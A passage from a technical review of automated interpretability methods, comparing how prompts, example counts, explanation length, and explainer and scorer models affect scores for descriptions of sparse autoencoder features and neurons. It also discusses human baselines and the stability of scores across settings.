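| With activation values | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Without activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Differences of 0.01 are hard to interpret. The middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.67 to 0.86, which for a roughly normal distribution implies a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.14. With $n=500$ features, the standard error of the median is then

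$$1.25\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}=1.25\times\frac{0.14}{\sqrt{500}}\approx 0.008$$

Comparing two prompts on the same features is more precise than this, but the gain in precision depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree. The values may help slightly or not at all.

Under the step-by-step prompt, the explainer had to list up to five marked words and look for patterns in them, then note what the texts had in common, and finally write an explanation. For this prompt, the demonstration about idioms also included sample reasoning, in which the positive tone is noticed only on a second look.

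Paulo and colleagues report no significant improvement from this prompt in their main text, but slightly higher scores in their appendix. The medians fit the main text better. The sample reasoning mentions activation values, so the natural comparison is with the prompt that includes them. Against that prompt, the median fuzzing score was unchanged, the detection score was 0.01 lower and the embedding score was 0.03 lower. Reasoning also took much more time and computation, so the team left it out of their main experiments.

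EleutherAI found in July 2024 that scores did not improve significantly when the explainer, Llama 3 70B, was prompted to reason step by step or given activation values or a list of the next words that each feature promotes. The model tended to "overthink" and write vague explanations based on irrelevant details.

Neither result shows a clear gain from reasoning. Only the earlier one indicates harm, but the later medians don't rule it out. Detection tests with random inactive texts rarely penalise broad explanations, so vaguer explanations could score almost as well. The lower embedding score would fit vaguer wording, though that score is a poor guide to quality. EleutherAI thought the explainer's size and compressed weights might explain why reasoning didn't help. The result may not apply to the many current models specially trained in long reasoning, since neither Llama model had such training.

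Showing the explainer the words a feature promotes did help with one feature that EleutherAI describes. The feature was active on unrelated function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer at first found no pattern. The promoted words were "her", "she", "herself" and similar forms, and after receiving them the explainer revised its answer to mention female pronouns. Such an explanation gets a low score on a detection test, because the scorer would have to predict where the model is about to write a pronoun. Average scores could therefore understate the value of this information for features that mainly affect the output.

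### Prompt tests with FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tested a wider range of prompt settings, on 1,000 random features from a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder with 16,000 features. They used four scores of their own, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

- **Clarity:** GPT-4o mini writes new texts from the description. The score measures how well the feature's activation separates them from ordinary texts.
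- **Responsiveness:** GPT-4o mini rates natural texts for the described concept. The score measures how well activation separates texts that clearly express it from texts that don't.
- **Purity:** This uses the same ratings, but measures how consistently the most strongly activating texts express the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** The researchers change the feature's activation and measure how much more often the model then writes about the concept.

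Clarity and responsiveness both equal $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$, so chance performance scores 0 and a gain of 0.02 corresponds to a gain of 0.01 in AUC. The standard prompt seems to have used marked tokens, two worked demonstrations and 15 activating examples. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these settings.

| Explainer's prompt | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
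| Standard | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Activation values instead of marks | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| No demonstrations | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 5 demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20 demonstrations | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 5 activating examples | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 50 activating examples | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Faithfulness stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 for every prompt. This is unsurprising, since none of these changes gave the explainer any information about how the feature affects the output.

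The higher scores with activation values seem to support showing them, and neurons of the same model gave a similar result. But the prompts differed in more than the values. The standard prompt already roughly indicated activation strength, with single brackets around tokens below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and double brackets around stronger ones. The numeric prompt left the text unmarked and listed the most active tokens after it, much like Lee and colleagues' summary layout with numbers added. Its instructions and demonstration were also different. Any of these changes could explain a score difference of 0.02 or 0.03.

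Worked demonstrations had the largest effect. Going from zero to 20 demonstrations raised clarity by 0.08, or about 0.04 in AUC, and most of this gain came with the first five. This is possibly because demonstrations show the explainer how specific to be. One demonstration marks the word "all" in three unrelated sentences and gives the answer "Presence of the word 'all'". With this example in the prompt, the explainer may be more likely to name a single word instead of a topic. The cost rose from $2.13 to $5.09 per 1,000 features, which is cheap for a few hundred features but expensive for millions.

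The variety of demonstrations may matter as well as their number. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that "a diverse few-shot prompt" was important for consistent results, both when Gemini Flash explained features and when it predicted activations, but they give no figures for this effect.

Puri and colleagues found a larger difference between their descriptions and Neuronpedia's for the same autoencoder, with clarity scores of 0.57 and 0.43 respectively. They attribute the contrast between the methods to the prompt and the preparation of the text, which they changed together. They had also used the same scores to refine their prompt on this layer, so some of the advantage may come from tuning the prompt to the evaluation.

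### How many examples, and how long

Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 10, 20, 40 or 60 activating examples per feature. Median fuzzing scores were 0.73, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75, and median detection scores were 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73. Both scores rose slightly up to 40 examples, then fell by 0.01 at 60, a drop small enough to be chance.

Some levelling off would occur even with a perfect explainer. If a pattern accounts for a share $p$ of a feature's active texts, the chance that $n$ random examples include it at least once is

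$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A pattern that accounts for 20% of the active texts has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten randomly sampled examples. For a pattern that accounts for 5%, the chance is 40% with ten examples, 64% with 20, 87% with 40 and 95% with 60. But mentioning the rarer pattern in the explanation can raise the hit rate by at most 0.05, which raises balanced accuracy by at most 0.025. Going from 40 to 60 examples would therefore add about 0.002 to balanced accuracy, on average, for each such pattern.

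The explainer also has to write a short description, which leaves little room for rare cases, and it may miss a pattern in a long list. Paulo and colleagues report only that the benefit seems to saturate with the explainer they used. A stronger model might make better use of 60 examples, but the calculation above suggests the gain would still be modest.

In a review of earlier work, van der Ben and colleagues suggest that extra examples may make explanations more general rather than more accurate. Balanced accuracy can't distinguish between these effects. Suppose that with ten examples the scorer accepts 60% of active texts and rejects 82% of inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.71. The score would rise to 0.74 if these rates changed to 70% and 78%, which would mean a broader explanation, or to 63% and 85%, which would mean one that is better on both kinds of text.

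Later examples may mainly add breadth. The feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" again shows why. If one in ten uses of "stop" follows either word, three examples from a feature that responded to every "stop" would all have this form only once in a thousand cases. A careful explainer could therefore rule out the broader explanation after very few examples, but it might need dozens to learn about a rare second use of the feature.

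The results from Puri and colleagues suggest that more examples can also make descriptions more accurate. When the number of examples rose from five to 50, clarity for features rose from 0.56 to 0.60 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71. For neurons, clarity rose from 0.63 to 0.69. Clarity falls when a description is too broad, because many of the texts written from it fail to activate the feature. For example, one feature responded to "under someone's belt", but its description said only "belt", and clarity was low. If more examples had only made descriptions broader, clarity should not have risen.

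This evidence doesn't fully answer the question for Paulo and colleagues' experiment, because Puri and colleagues drew all their examples from the 1,000 sentences, out of almost 89 million, that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues drew theirs from the whole activation distribution, where additional examples are more likely to include new and weaker uses of the feature. More examples may make explanations more specific in Puri and colleagues' setup but broader in Paulo and colleagues'. Reporting the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate separately for each number of examples would test this.

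Example length matters partly because longer examples leave room for fewer of them in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues normally used 32 tokens per example and found no significant change in scores when they varied this somewhat. They still expect their pipeline to miss features that depend on longer passages. If such features are a small minority, better explanations for them would barely change a median score. The finding therefore supports short examples as a default for most features, but not for features that track the topic of a whole document. Van der Ben and colleagues also used 32 tokens, and cite Paulo and colleagues' result as their reason.

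### Limits on explanation length

Most explainer prompts include an instruction to be brief. Puri and colleagues, for example, asked for "very few words". A longer explanation can cover more cases, and the usual scores don't penalise length, so a difference in score between two explainers could come partly from the length of their explanations.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested a limit on explanation length because GPT-4o mini tended to write longer explanations than Gemini Flash. Their normal prompt asked for one or two sentences, and the alternative allowed at most ten words. They tested both prompts on features from the small research model Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. On Apertus-8B, the ten-word limit lowered simulation and detection scores for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash. On Pythia-160M, it had little effect. The evidence on detection is uncertain because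 the figure caption describes the effect as minimal, contrary to the main text.

The simulation score is the most likely to drop under a word limit. Predicting an activation requires details about which part of a phrase matters and in what context, and these are the easiest details to cut. The two models may differ because features of Apertus-8B take more words to describe. Its autoencoder has four times as many features as the one for Pythia-160M, and Puri and colleagues found that descriptions fit less well in larger autoencoders, perhaps because the concepts are more finely divided. This is a guess, because there are only two language models to compare and they differ in many other ways.

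These experiments did not test a related instruction, which tells the explainer to say when it finds no clear pattern. Puri and colleagues told the explainer to answer "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the examples had no coherent theme, and van der Ben and colleagues told it to say when a pattern was unclear. Paulo and colleagues' prompt does not include this option, so the explainer has to describe a pattern even when there is none. This could affect average scores, depending on how a study counts features without a description.

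### The scorer's prompt

The comparisons above changed the explainer's prompt and kept the scorer's instructions fixed. That is the right design for comparing explanations, but the scorer's prompt could also affect the results, and researchers have tested it much less. Van der Ben and colleagues also reworded finished explanations, which changed part of the scorer's input but not its instructions.

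Tests with the same name can use different prompts. For detection, Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer to return 1 if a sentence "is correctly labeled" and 0 if its tokens are mislabeled. This wording belongs to the fuzzing test, since the texts in a detection test have no labels, but the worked demonstrations that follow probably make the task clear anyway. Van der Ben and colleagues reused the instruction word for word, but the prompt they print has no demonstrations. For simulation, they request one number per text, although they describe the score as a token-by-token comparison of activations. Their scores may therefore not be comparable with scores of the same name in earlier studies.

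Instructions can also make a scorer more or less likely to accept a text. In their rating prompt, Puri and colleagues instruct the judge to rate conservatively and choose the lower rating when in doubt. The judge will be in doubt about more texts when a description is vague, so this instruction probably affects vague descriptions most. A more lenient prompt might narrow the gap between vague and precise descriptions, or even reverse some rankings.

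After Llama 3 70B did badly on wrongly marked tokens in the 2024 fuzzing test, EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard and proposed measuring whether more demonstrations would help the scorer. Without this measurement, researchers cannot tell whether a low fuzzing score comes from a bad explanation or from a scorer that could not do the task even with a good one.

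## Experiments on the size of the explainer and the scorer

Many pipelines use one model both to write explanations and to score them. Replacing that model with a larger one changes both the explanations and the scoring, so a higher score could come from either. The most informative experiments changed only the explainer or only the scorer. In these experiments, replacing a very small model with a medium-sized one produced clear gains, and further increases in size produced smaller or uncertain gains.

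### From small explainers to large ones

Paulo and colleagues compared explanations by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person. "8B" and "70B" are the Llama models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Llama 70B appears to have scored all the explanations. The table gives median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
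|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Going from Llama 8B to Llama 70B raised the fuzzing score by 0.06 and the detection score by 0.04. No change to the prompt or the examples in the same study had a larger effect on either score. The difference between autoencoders with 131,000 and 16,000 features was smaller for fuzzing (0.03) and the same for detection (0.04). Going beyond Llama 70B hardly changed either score. Llama 8B had at least three quarters of Llama 70B's advantage over random explanations.

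The comparison may be slightly unfair to Claude, because Paulo and colleagues had not optimised their prompts for it and thought its explanations might improve if they did. The human explanations and the simulation scores each cover only 100 features. If fuzzing scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14 across features, as their interquartile range suggests, the standard error of a median over 100 features is about 0.018. The human's fuzzing score of 0.75 is therefore compatible with a true value between about 0.71 and 0.79.

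Earlier studies also found that better models write better explanations. EleutherAI found this in July 2024 with 350 features of GPT-2, and described open models as somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI reported in 2023 that average scores for neurons rose as the explainer became more capable. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on that work, describes the improvement as slow.

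Puri and colleagues covered a wider range of sizes, with GPT-4o mini as the judge throughout.

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement came between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Part of this improvement has little to do with understanding features, because the smallest model often failed to follow the required answer format. From Llama 8B upwards, moving to the next model in the table never added more than 0.04 to any score. GPT-4o mini beat Llama 70B only on clarity, the score for which the judge writes new texts from the description. GPT-4o mini was judging its own descriptions, and it may find its own wording easier to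 write from.

GPT-4o had the highest scores, but Puri and colleagues' standard setup almost exactly matched them when the prompt had 20 demonstrations instead of two. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' better prompt layouts helped GPT-3.5 about as much as a switch to GPT-4. For anyone with millions of features to explain, it is probably worth improving the prompt before paying for a larger model.

### The same explanations with different scorers

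Paulo and colleagues also kept the explanations fixed and changed the scorer. The table again gives medians.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The same explanation can thus score 0.04 to 0.06 lower when the scorer is a smaller model. However, the fuzzing and detection scores for Llama 8B as a scorer exactly match those for Llama 8B as an explainer, including the interquartile ranges, which would be very unlikely in two separate experiments. Paulo and colleagues may have copied one row by mistake, or both rows may come from a single run, perhaps with Llama 8B in both roles. The size of each effect is therefore less certain than it appears from the tables, though other studies support the direction.

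The median detection score was 0.02 lower with Claude as the scorer than with Llama 70B, but Claude's scores were more spread out. The middle half ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 with Claude and from 0.63 to 0.85 with Llama 70B. Claude may have applied the explanations more strictly, which would raise the scores of good explanations and lower those of bad ones. A better scorer does not have to give a higher median, because bad explanations should get low scores.

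In its GPT-2 experiment, EleutherAI likewise found that smaller scorers gave lower scores to the same explanations. But the scores correlated across scorer sizes, and EleutherAI suggested that researchers could estimate a calibration curve to convert one scorer's scores into another's. A small scorer may therefore be good enough to rank features within one study, but without such a curve its scores would not be comparable with those from a larger scorer in another study.

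Puri and colleagues tested the judging step more directly. They had several models rate whether a text expressed a described concept, and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. For texts that GPT-4o rated as showing no sign of the concept, agreement rose from 64% for Llama 1B to 82% for Llama 8B, 89% for Llama 70B and 93% for GPT-4o mini. For texts that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing it, agreement was 21%, 86%, 93% and 79% for the same models. They concluded that models smaller than Llama 8B are probably too small for the best results.

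GPT-4o found no sign of the concept in 243,233 cases and a clear expression of it in only 19,716. Llama 8B disagreed with GPT-4o on 18% of the first group. That is about 44,000 cases, more than twice the number of clear expressions. Some of these errors do no harm, because the method discards texts rated as partial matches. The rest would count as examples of the concept and make a good description look impure.

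GPT-4o mini was better at rejecting texts without the concept, while Llama 70B was better at recognizing clear cases. So two capable scorers can differ in how readily they judge that a text contains the concept, and the choice between them can favor narrow or broad explanations. GPT-4o's ratings can also be wrong, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company, may share some of its mistakes.

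### Why simulation needs a stronger scorer

Of the three scores, only simulation was higher with Claude as the scorer than with Llama 70B. Simulation is also the hardest task, because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token instead of giving one yes-or-no answer per text.

The explanation of one feature in Paulo and colleagues' study described words that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement or progression. In a passage about closing something down within three months, the feature was active in "to close down", but the scorer picked "waited" and the "to" in "waited for Mr. Smith to speak". A detection scorer that labeled this passage as activating the feature would have been right, even if it based that label on the wrong words. The feature's simulation score was 0.04.

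Features are active on so few tokens that small error rates do a lot of damage. Suppose that activations are simply on or off, a share $\pi$ of tokens is active, and the scorer marks a share $h$ of active tokens and a share $f$ of inactive ones. The correlation between predictions and real values is then

$$r=(h-f)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=\pi h+(1-\pi)f$$

where $q$ is the share of all tokens that the scorer marks. In texts of 32 tokens with one active token each, a scorer with $h=0.9$ and $f=0.02$ gets a correlation of 0.72. If it wrongly marks 10% of inactive tokens instead of 2%, the correlation drops to 0.42. Balanced accuracy for the same predictions would drop only from 0.94 to 0.90. Real activations also vary in strength, which gives a weak scorer another way to go wrong.

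The format of the simulation task also makes it harder. In EleutherAI's setup, the simulation prompt for five texts took about 24,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 800 for detection or fuzzing. EleutherAI thought detection was closer to what language models see in training, and expected smaller models to give reliable detection scores.

Some evidence suggests that a stronger simulator reduces noise in simulation scores. On 100 features, Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with Claude for simulation only. The rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and simulation's correlations with detection and embedding scores each rose by 0.07. The sample is small, but less noise would produce these increases.

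Simulation with a strong scorer is expensive. Paulo and colleagues suggest that it is fair to compare fuzzing or detection with Llama 70B to simulation with Claude. For 100,000 features, simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $31,500 with the shortcut that needs token probabilities and $219,100 without it, while fuzzing or detection would each cost less than $700. The higher figure for simulation is the realistic one because providers of the leading closed models did not supply those probabilities.

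### Better explanations that a weak scorer can't use

The similar scores of Llama 70B, Claude and the human could mean that all three explained the features equally well. They could also mean that the scorer or the test could not register the differences. Suppose that an ideal reader would achieve a balanced accuracy of $B$ with an explanation, but the actual scorer applies it properly to only a share $c$ of the texts and guesses on the rest. The expected score is then

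$$s=cB+\frac{1-c}{2}$$

With $c=0.6$, explanations that deserve scores of 0.80 and 0.90 would get 0.68 and 0.74. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. If the noise stays the same, a study needs about 2.8 times as many features to detect the smaller gap.

A better explanation can even score slightly lower than a worse one if it is harder to apply. For example, a simple explanation might score 0.80 and a more detailed one 0.90 if the scorer applied them properly to every text. If the scorer manages this on 70% of the texts with the simple explanation but only 50% with the detailed one, and scores 0.50 by guessing on the rest, the explanations get 0.71 and 0.70. Something like this may have happened to the human explanations in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, where the scorer did badly with the longer explanation of the "so far" feature.

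The simulation scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison of explainers give a reason to doubt that explanation quality had levelled off. The human's explanations scored 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama 70B's, even though fuzzing and detection showed no human advantage. The human may have described more exactly which tokens matter, which would raise simulation scores more than detection scores. The reported ranges are 0.32 to 0.39 for the human and 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude. Paulo and colleagues label these as the middle half of the scores, but individual features in the same paper score anywhere from 0.04 to 0.73, so such narrow ranges may instead show the uncertainty of the median. In that case the human advantage is probably real.

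Replacing Llama 70B with Claude also raised the median simulation score more when Claude was the scorer (by 0.04) than when it was the explainer (by 0.01). Simulation scores therefore seem to be limited partly by how well the scorer uses the explanation. A stronger scorer did not raise the median for detection, where scores are more likely limited by the random inactive texts, which rarely test the finer points of an explanation. Some features may also have no short explanation, which no explainer or scorer could fix. Having Claude score both the human's explanations and its own would help to separate these possibilities, but Paulo and colleagues do not report such a test.

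### Training a small model to explain

Training a small model specifically to write explanations might make up for its size. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tried this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), using neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of sparse autoencoder features. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, scored them by simulation, and trained GPT-4o mini to produce the highest-scoring one directly. They then trained Llama 8B on descriptions from the improved model.

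The trained Llama 8B scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o mini, which scored higher than the original. To match the best of 50 descriptions from the trained GPT-4o mini, the original would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron, so by this measure training substituted for a larger model.

Choi and colleagues also trained a scorer, a Llama 8B model, to predict activations from descriptions. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions got an average simulation score of 0.61 with this scorer and 0.38 with a Llama 70B that was prompted but not trained for this task. That difference is much larger than any effect of scorer size in Paulo and colleagues' experiment. However, Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer can learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to people, and could then give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to a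 human reader.

Puri and colleagues tested Transluce's descriptions with their own measures and found that many had high simulation scores but low purity. Descriptions of the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better in clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and they were worse in purity. Puri and colleagues' descriptions had slightly lower clarity than Transluce's but much higher responsiveness and purity. They blame Transluce's training, which rewarded only simulation. The size of their advantage is uncertain because they had refined their prompts with the same measures they used for this comparison. This doesn't affect the finding that simulation scores and purity are only weakly linked.

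Meng and colleagues trained versions of SAEVerbalizer based on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. Each version reads a feature's decoder direction and writes an explanation, which a language model compares with the one on Neuronpedia. Size still mattered a great deal after training. With 12,000 training examples, and features taken from about a quarter of the way through the network, the explanations agreed for 20% of features with the 1-billion-parameter model, 33% with the 4-billion and 48% with the 27-billion. Quadrupling the training data for the largest version raised agreement only from 48% to 52%.

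Each version explained features of the model it was built from, so the explained model grew along with the explainer. This probably doesn't account for the gain, because scores in OpenAI's experiments on neurons fell sharply as the explained model grew, according to Atkinson and Feucht. If the same holds for features, Meng and colleagues' figures understate the benefit of a larger explainer. A more serious limitation is that the scores measure agreement with Neuronpedia's explanations, which come from top-activating examples. Meng and colleagues point out that such agreement does not establish that an explanation is correct. Larger models may score higher partly because they are better at reproducing that style. The scores also can't be compared with detection or simulation scores, because they don't involve predicting activations.

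### How people compare with explainers

Researchers often use human explanations as a benchmark, but the results have varied. In 2023, OpenAI hired contractors to explain neurons and found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than theirs. In 2024, EleutherAI found human and model explanations similar, based on 35 features that one of the researchers, Gonçalo Paulo, explained himself. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's later test, the human experts' explanations scored 16 points below those from the standard pipeline.

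Choi and colleagues made the most careful comparison of human and automated descriptions. Four experts wrote descriptions, and the expert with the highest scores, a member of the team, then described 100 neurons. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer and could revise each description to improve its score. On separate test texts, the human descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61, and the automated description scored higher for 75 neurons. Because the scorer had been trained on similar automated descriptions, the team repeated the test with Llama 70B, which had not. The gap narrowed, with averages of 0.34 for the human descriptions and 0.38 for the automated ones, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons.

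The trained GPT-4o mini produced the automated descriptions, with 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert made three on average. This fairly compares what each method can deliver, since generating more attempts with a model takes little effort. It does not show that a single automated description is better than a single human one.

Much of the disagreement between studies probably arises because the people writing explanations had different goals. Choi and colleagues' expert could work towards a higher score, while EleutherAI notes that people don't always write to maximise fuzzing and detection scores. An explainer that matches a human score has therefore matched one person's effort under one set of rules, and a better-informed or more motivated person might score higher.

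### Tests with newer models

Most of the explainers in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but it concerns single weights in specially trained models, not autoencoder features. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if its explanation scored at least 0.75. The share of interpretable weights was higher with the stronger language models, by up to about 30 percentage points.

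A count of scores above a threshold can exaggerate a modest change, which may partly explain why this gain looks so much larger than the differences between large explainers elsewhere. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.14, similar to that of Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores, a rise of 0.11 in the average could lift the share above 0.75 from 35% to 65%. That rise would still be larger than any step between large explainers in the earlier tests. The researchers seem to have changed the model throughout the pipeline, so part of the gain may come from better scoring.

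Among the explained models, the sparse model ranked first, a dense model of the same design second and Pythia last. This order was the same with all three language models and at every threshold, although using a stronger language model changed how many weights passed.

In a smaller test on actual features, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each rate the coherence of every feature's examples three times, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the two models' average ratings was 0.74, so they ranked the features similarly overall but could still disagree considerably about a single feature. Neither model had to predict activations from an explanation, so the result is little evidence of which would be the better explainer or scorer.

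### Exchanging the two roles

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a comparison between two kinds of autoencoder holds when two models swap the roles of explainer and scorer. In many language models, a few extremely large values put most of the variation in activity along a single direction. The researchers trained one set of autoencoders normally and another with this direction removed from the input, a method they call bypass. For each of eight language models, they took the 100 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions and measured how well explanations predicted the features' activity.

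Qwen2.5 32B explained the features and Mistral Small 24B scored the explanations, and then the two models swapped roles. The table gives the change in AUC from standard to bypass autoencoders. The harder inactive texts are those that activate a similar feature.

| Explained model | Random inactive texts: Qwen explains | Random inactive texts: Mistral explains | Harder inactive texts: Qwen explains | Harder inactive texts: Mistral explains |
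|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.19 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.20 | +0.11 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

With random inactive texts, the direction of the change was the same for all eight models whether Qwen or Mistral explained. Bypass helped in the first five, and the 95% intervals for those gains exclude zero in both arrangements, but the gains were about two to five times as large when Qwen explained. With harder inactive texts and Mistral as the explainer, the gain disappeared for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B and was close to zero for Pythia-6.9B. Only Pythia-1.4B kept a gain of more than 0.03.

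The difference comes almost entirely from the standard autoencoders. With random inactive texts, the important features of GPT-2's standard autoencoder scored 0.47 with Qwen as the explainer and 0.67 with Mistral. The corresponding bypass features scored 0.73 with Qwen and 0.72 with Mistral. The other four models that gained from bypass show the same pattern with smaller differences.

In all eight models, however, scores for 100 randomly chosen features of each standard autoencoder were 0.02 to 0.06 higher when Qwen explained and Mistral scored. The better arrangement therefore depended on the kind of feature, and a study that used only one arrangement would have reported a much larger or smaller benefit from bypass. Swapping Mistral and Qwen changed both roles at once, so Mistral may have written better explanations of the difficult features, or Qwen may have been better at applying them.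 Having each model also score its own explanations would help to show which.

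## A study that repeated the measurement under different settings

Most of the experiments so far compare averages over hundreds of features. An average can stay the same while the ranking of the features changes. This matters to anyone choosing particular features, for example to steer a model. In a study published in July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues explained and scored the same features several times, changing one setting at a time. They concluded that these settings affect scores more than the type of autoencoder does. Their data support some of this, but the comparison with autoencoder types has serious problems.

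### What the team varied

The study covered two language models. For Pythia-160M, the team used autoencoders with 16,384 features from *SAEBench*. For Apertus-8B, they trained their own, with up to 65,536 features. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and varied five things:

- the corpus: the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the autoencoders), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code, with 10,000 texts of 32 tokens from each
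- the draw: five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: each explanation and three paraphrases of it
- the architecture: standard, BatchTopK or Matryoshka autoencoders

A standard autoencoder penalises large activations. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, averaging 160 per token in this study. Matryoshka autoencoders arrange features in nested groups, and the smaller groups must reconstruct the input on their own. All experiments except the last used BatchTopK.

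Except in the draw experiment, the explainer received the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. Gemini Flash scored all the explanations, so it often scored its own. The detection test used ten texts that activated the feature and ten random texts that did not.

Besides detection, fuzzing and simulation, the team used the purity score of Puri and colleagues. After the scorer has rated the texts for the described concept, partial matches drop out. The rest go in order of activation, strongest first, and purity is their average precision:

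$$\text{AP}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ texts that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts that are among the first $j$. If four texts remain and the first and third express the concept, purity is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. If the first and second express it, purity is 1. The chance level depends on how many of the texts express the concept, so it is not fixed at 0.5.

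### Two measures of stability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If features' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated measurements of each feature also have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.5. If the standard deviation of the repeated measurements is only 0.05, the ICC is 0.8. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, add that the value needed depends on the purpose of the measurement. The ICC can also be low because the features have similar long-run averages. If those averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, the ICC would drop from 0.8 to 0.26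 with the same measurement noise of 0.05.

The second measure compares lists of the highest-scoring features. If $A$ and $B$ are the top $k$ features under two conditions, and $N$ is the number of features tested, then

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{lift}=\frac{J}{k/(2N-k)}$$

$J$ is the Jaccard overlap, and the lift compares it with the overlap expected by chance. For 239 Pythia features and $k=10$, simulation had a lift of 0.82 across draws, which corresponds to about a third of a feature shared by two top-ten lists, slightly less than the 0.4 expected by chance. For 267 features, detection had a lift of 42.87 across paraphrases, which corresponds to nine shared features out of ten.

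### The same test texts or new ones

The table gives the ICC for each setting, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
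| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection on Pythia shows the main pattern, with an ICC of 0.82 across paraphrases and 0.75 across explainers, but only 0.18 across draws and 0.15 across corpora. A paraphrase or a second explainer's description was tested on the same texts as the original, while a new draw or corpus apparently brought new ones. The test texts therefore seem to have mattered much more than the wording of the explanation.

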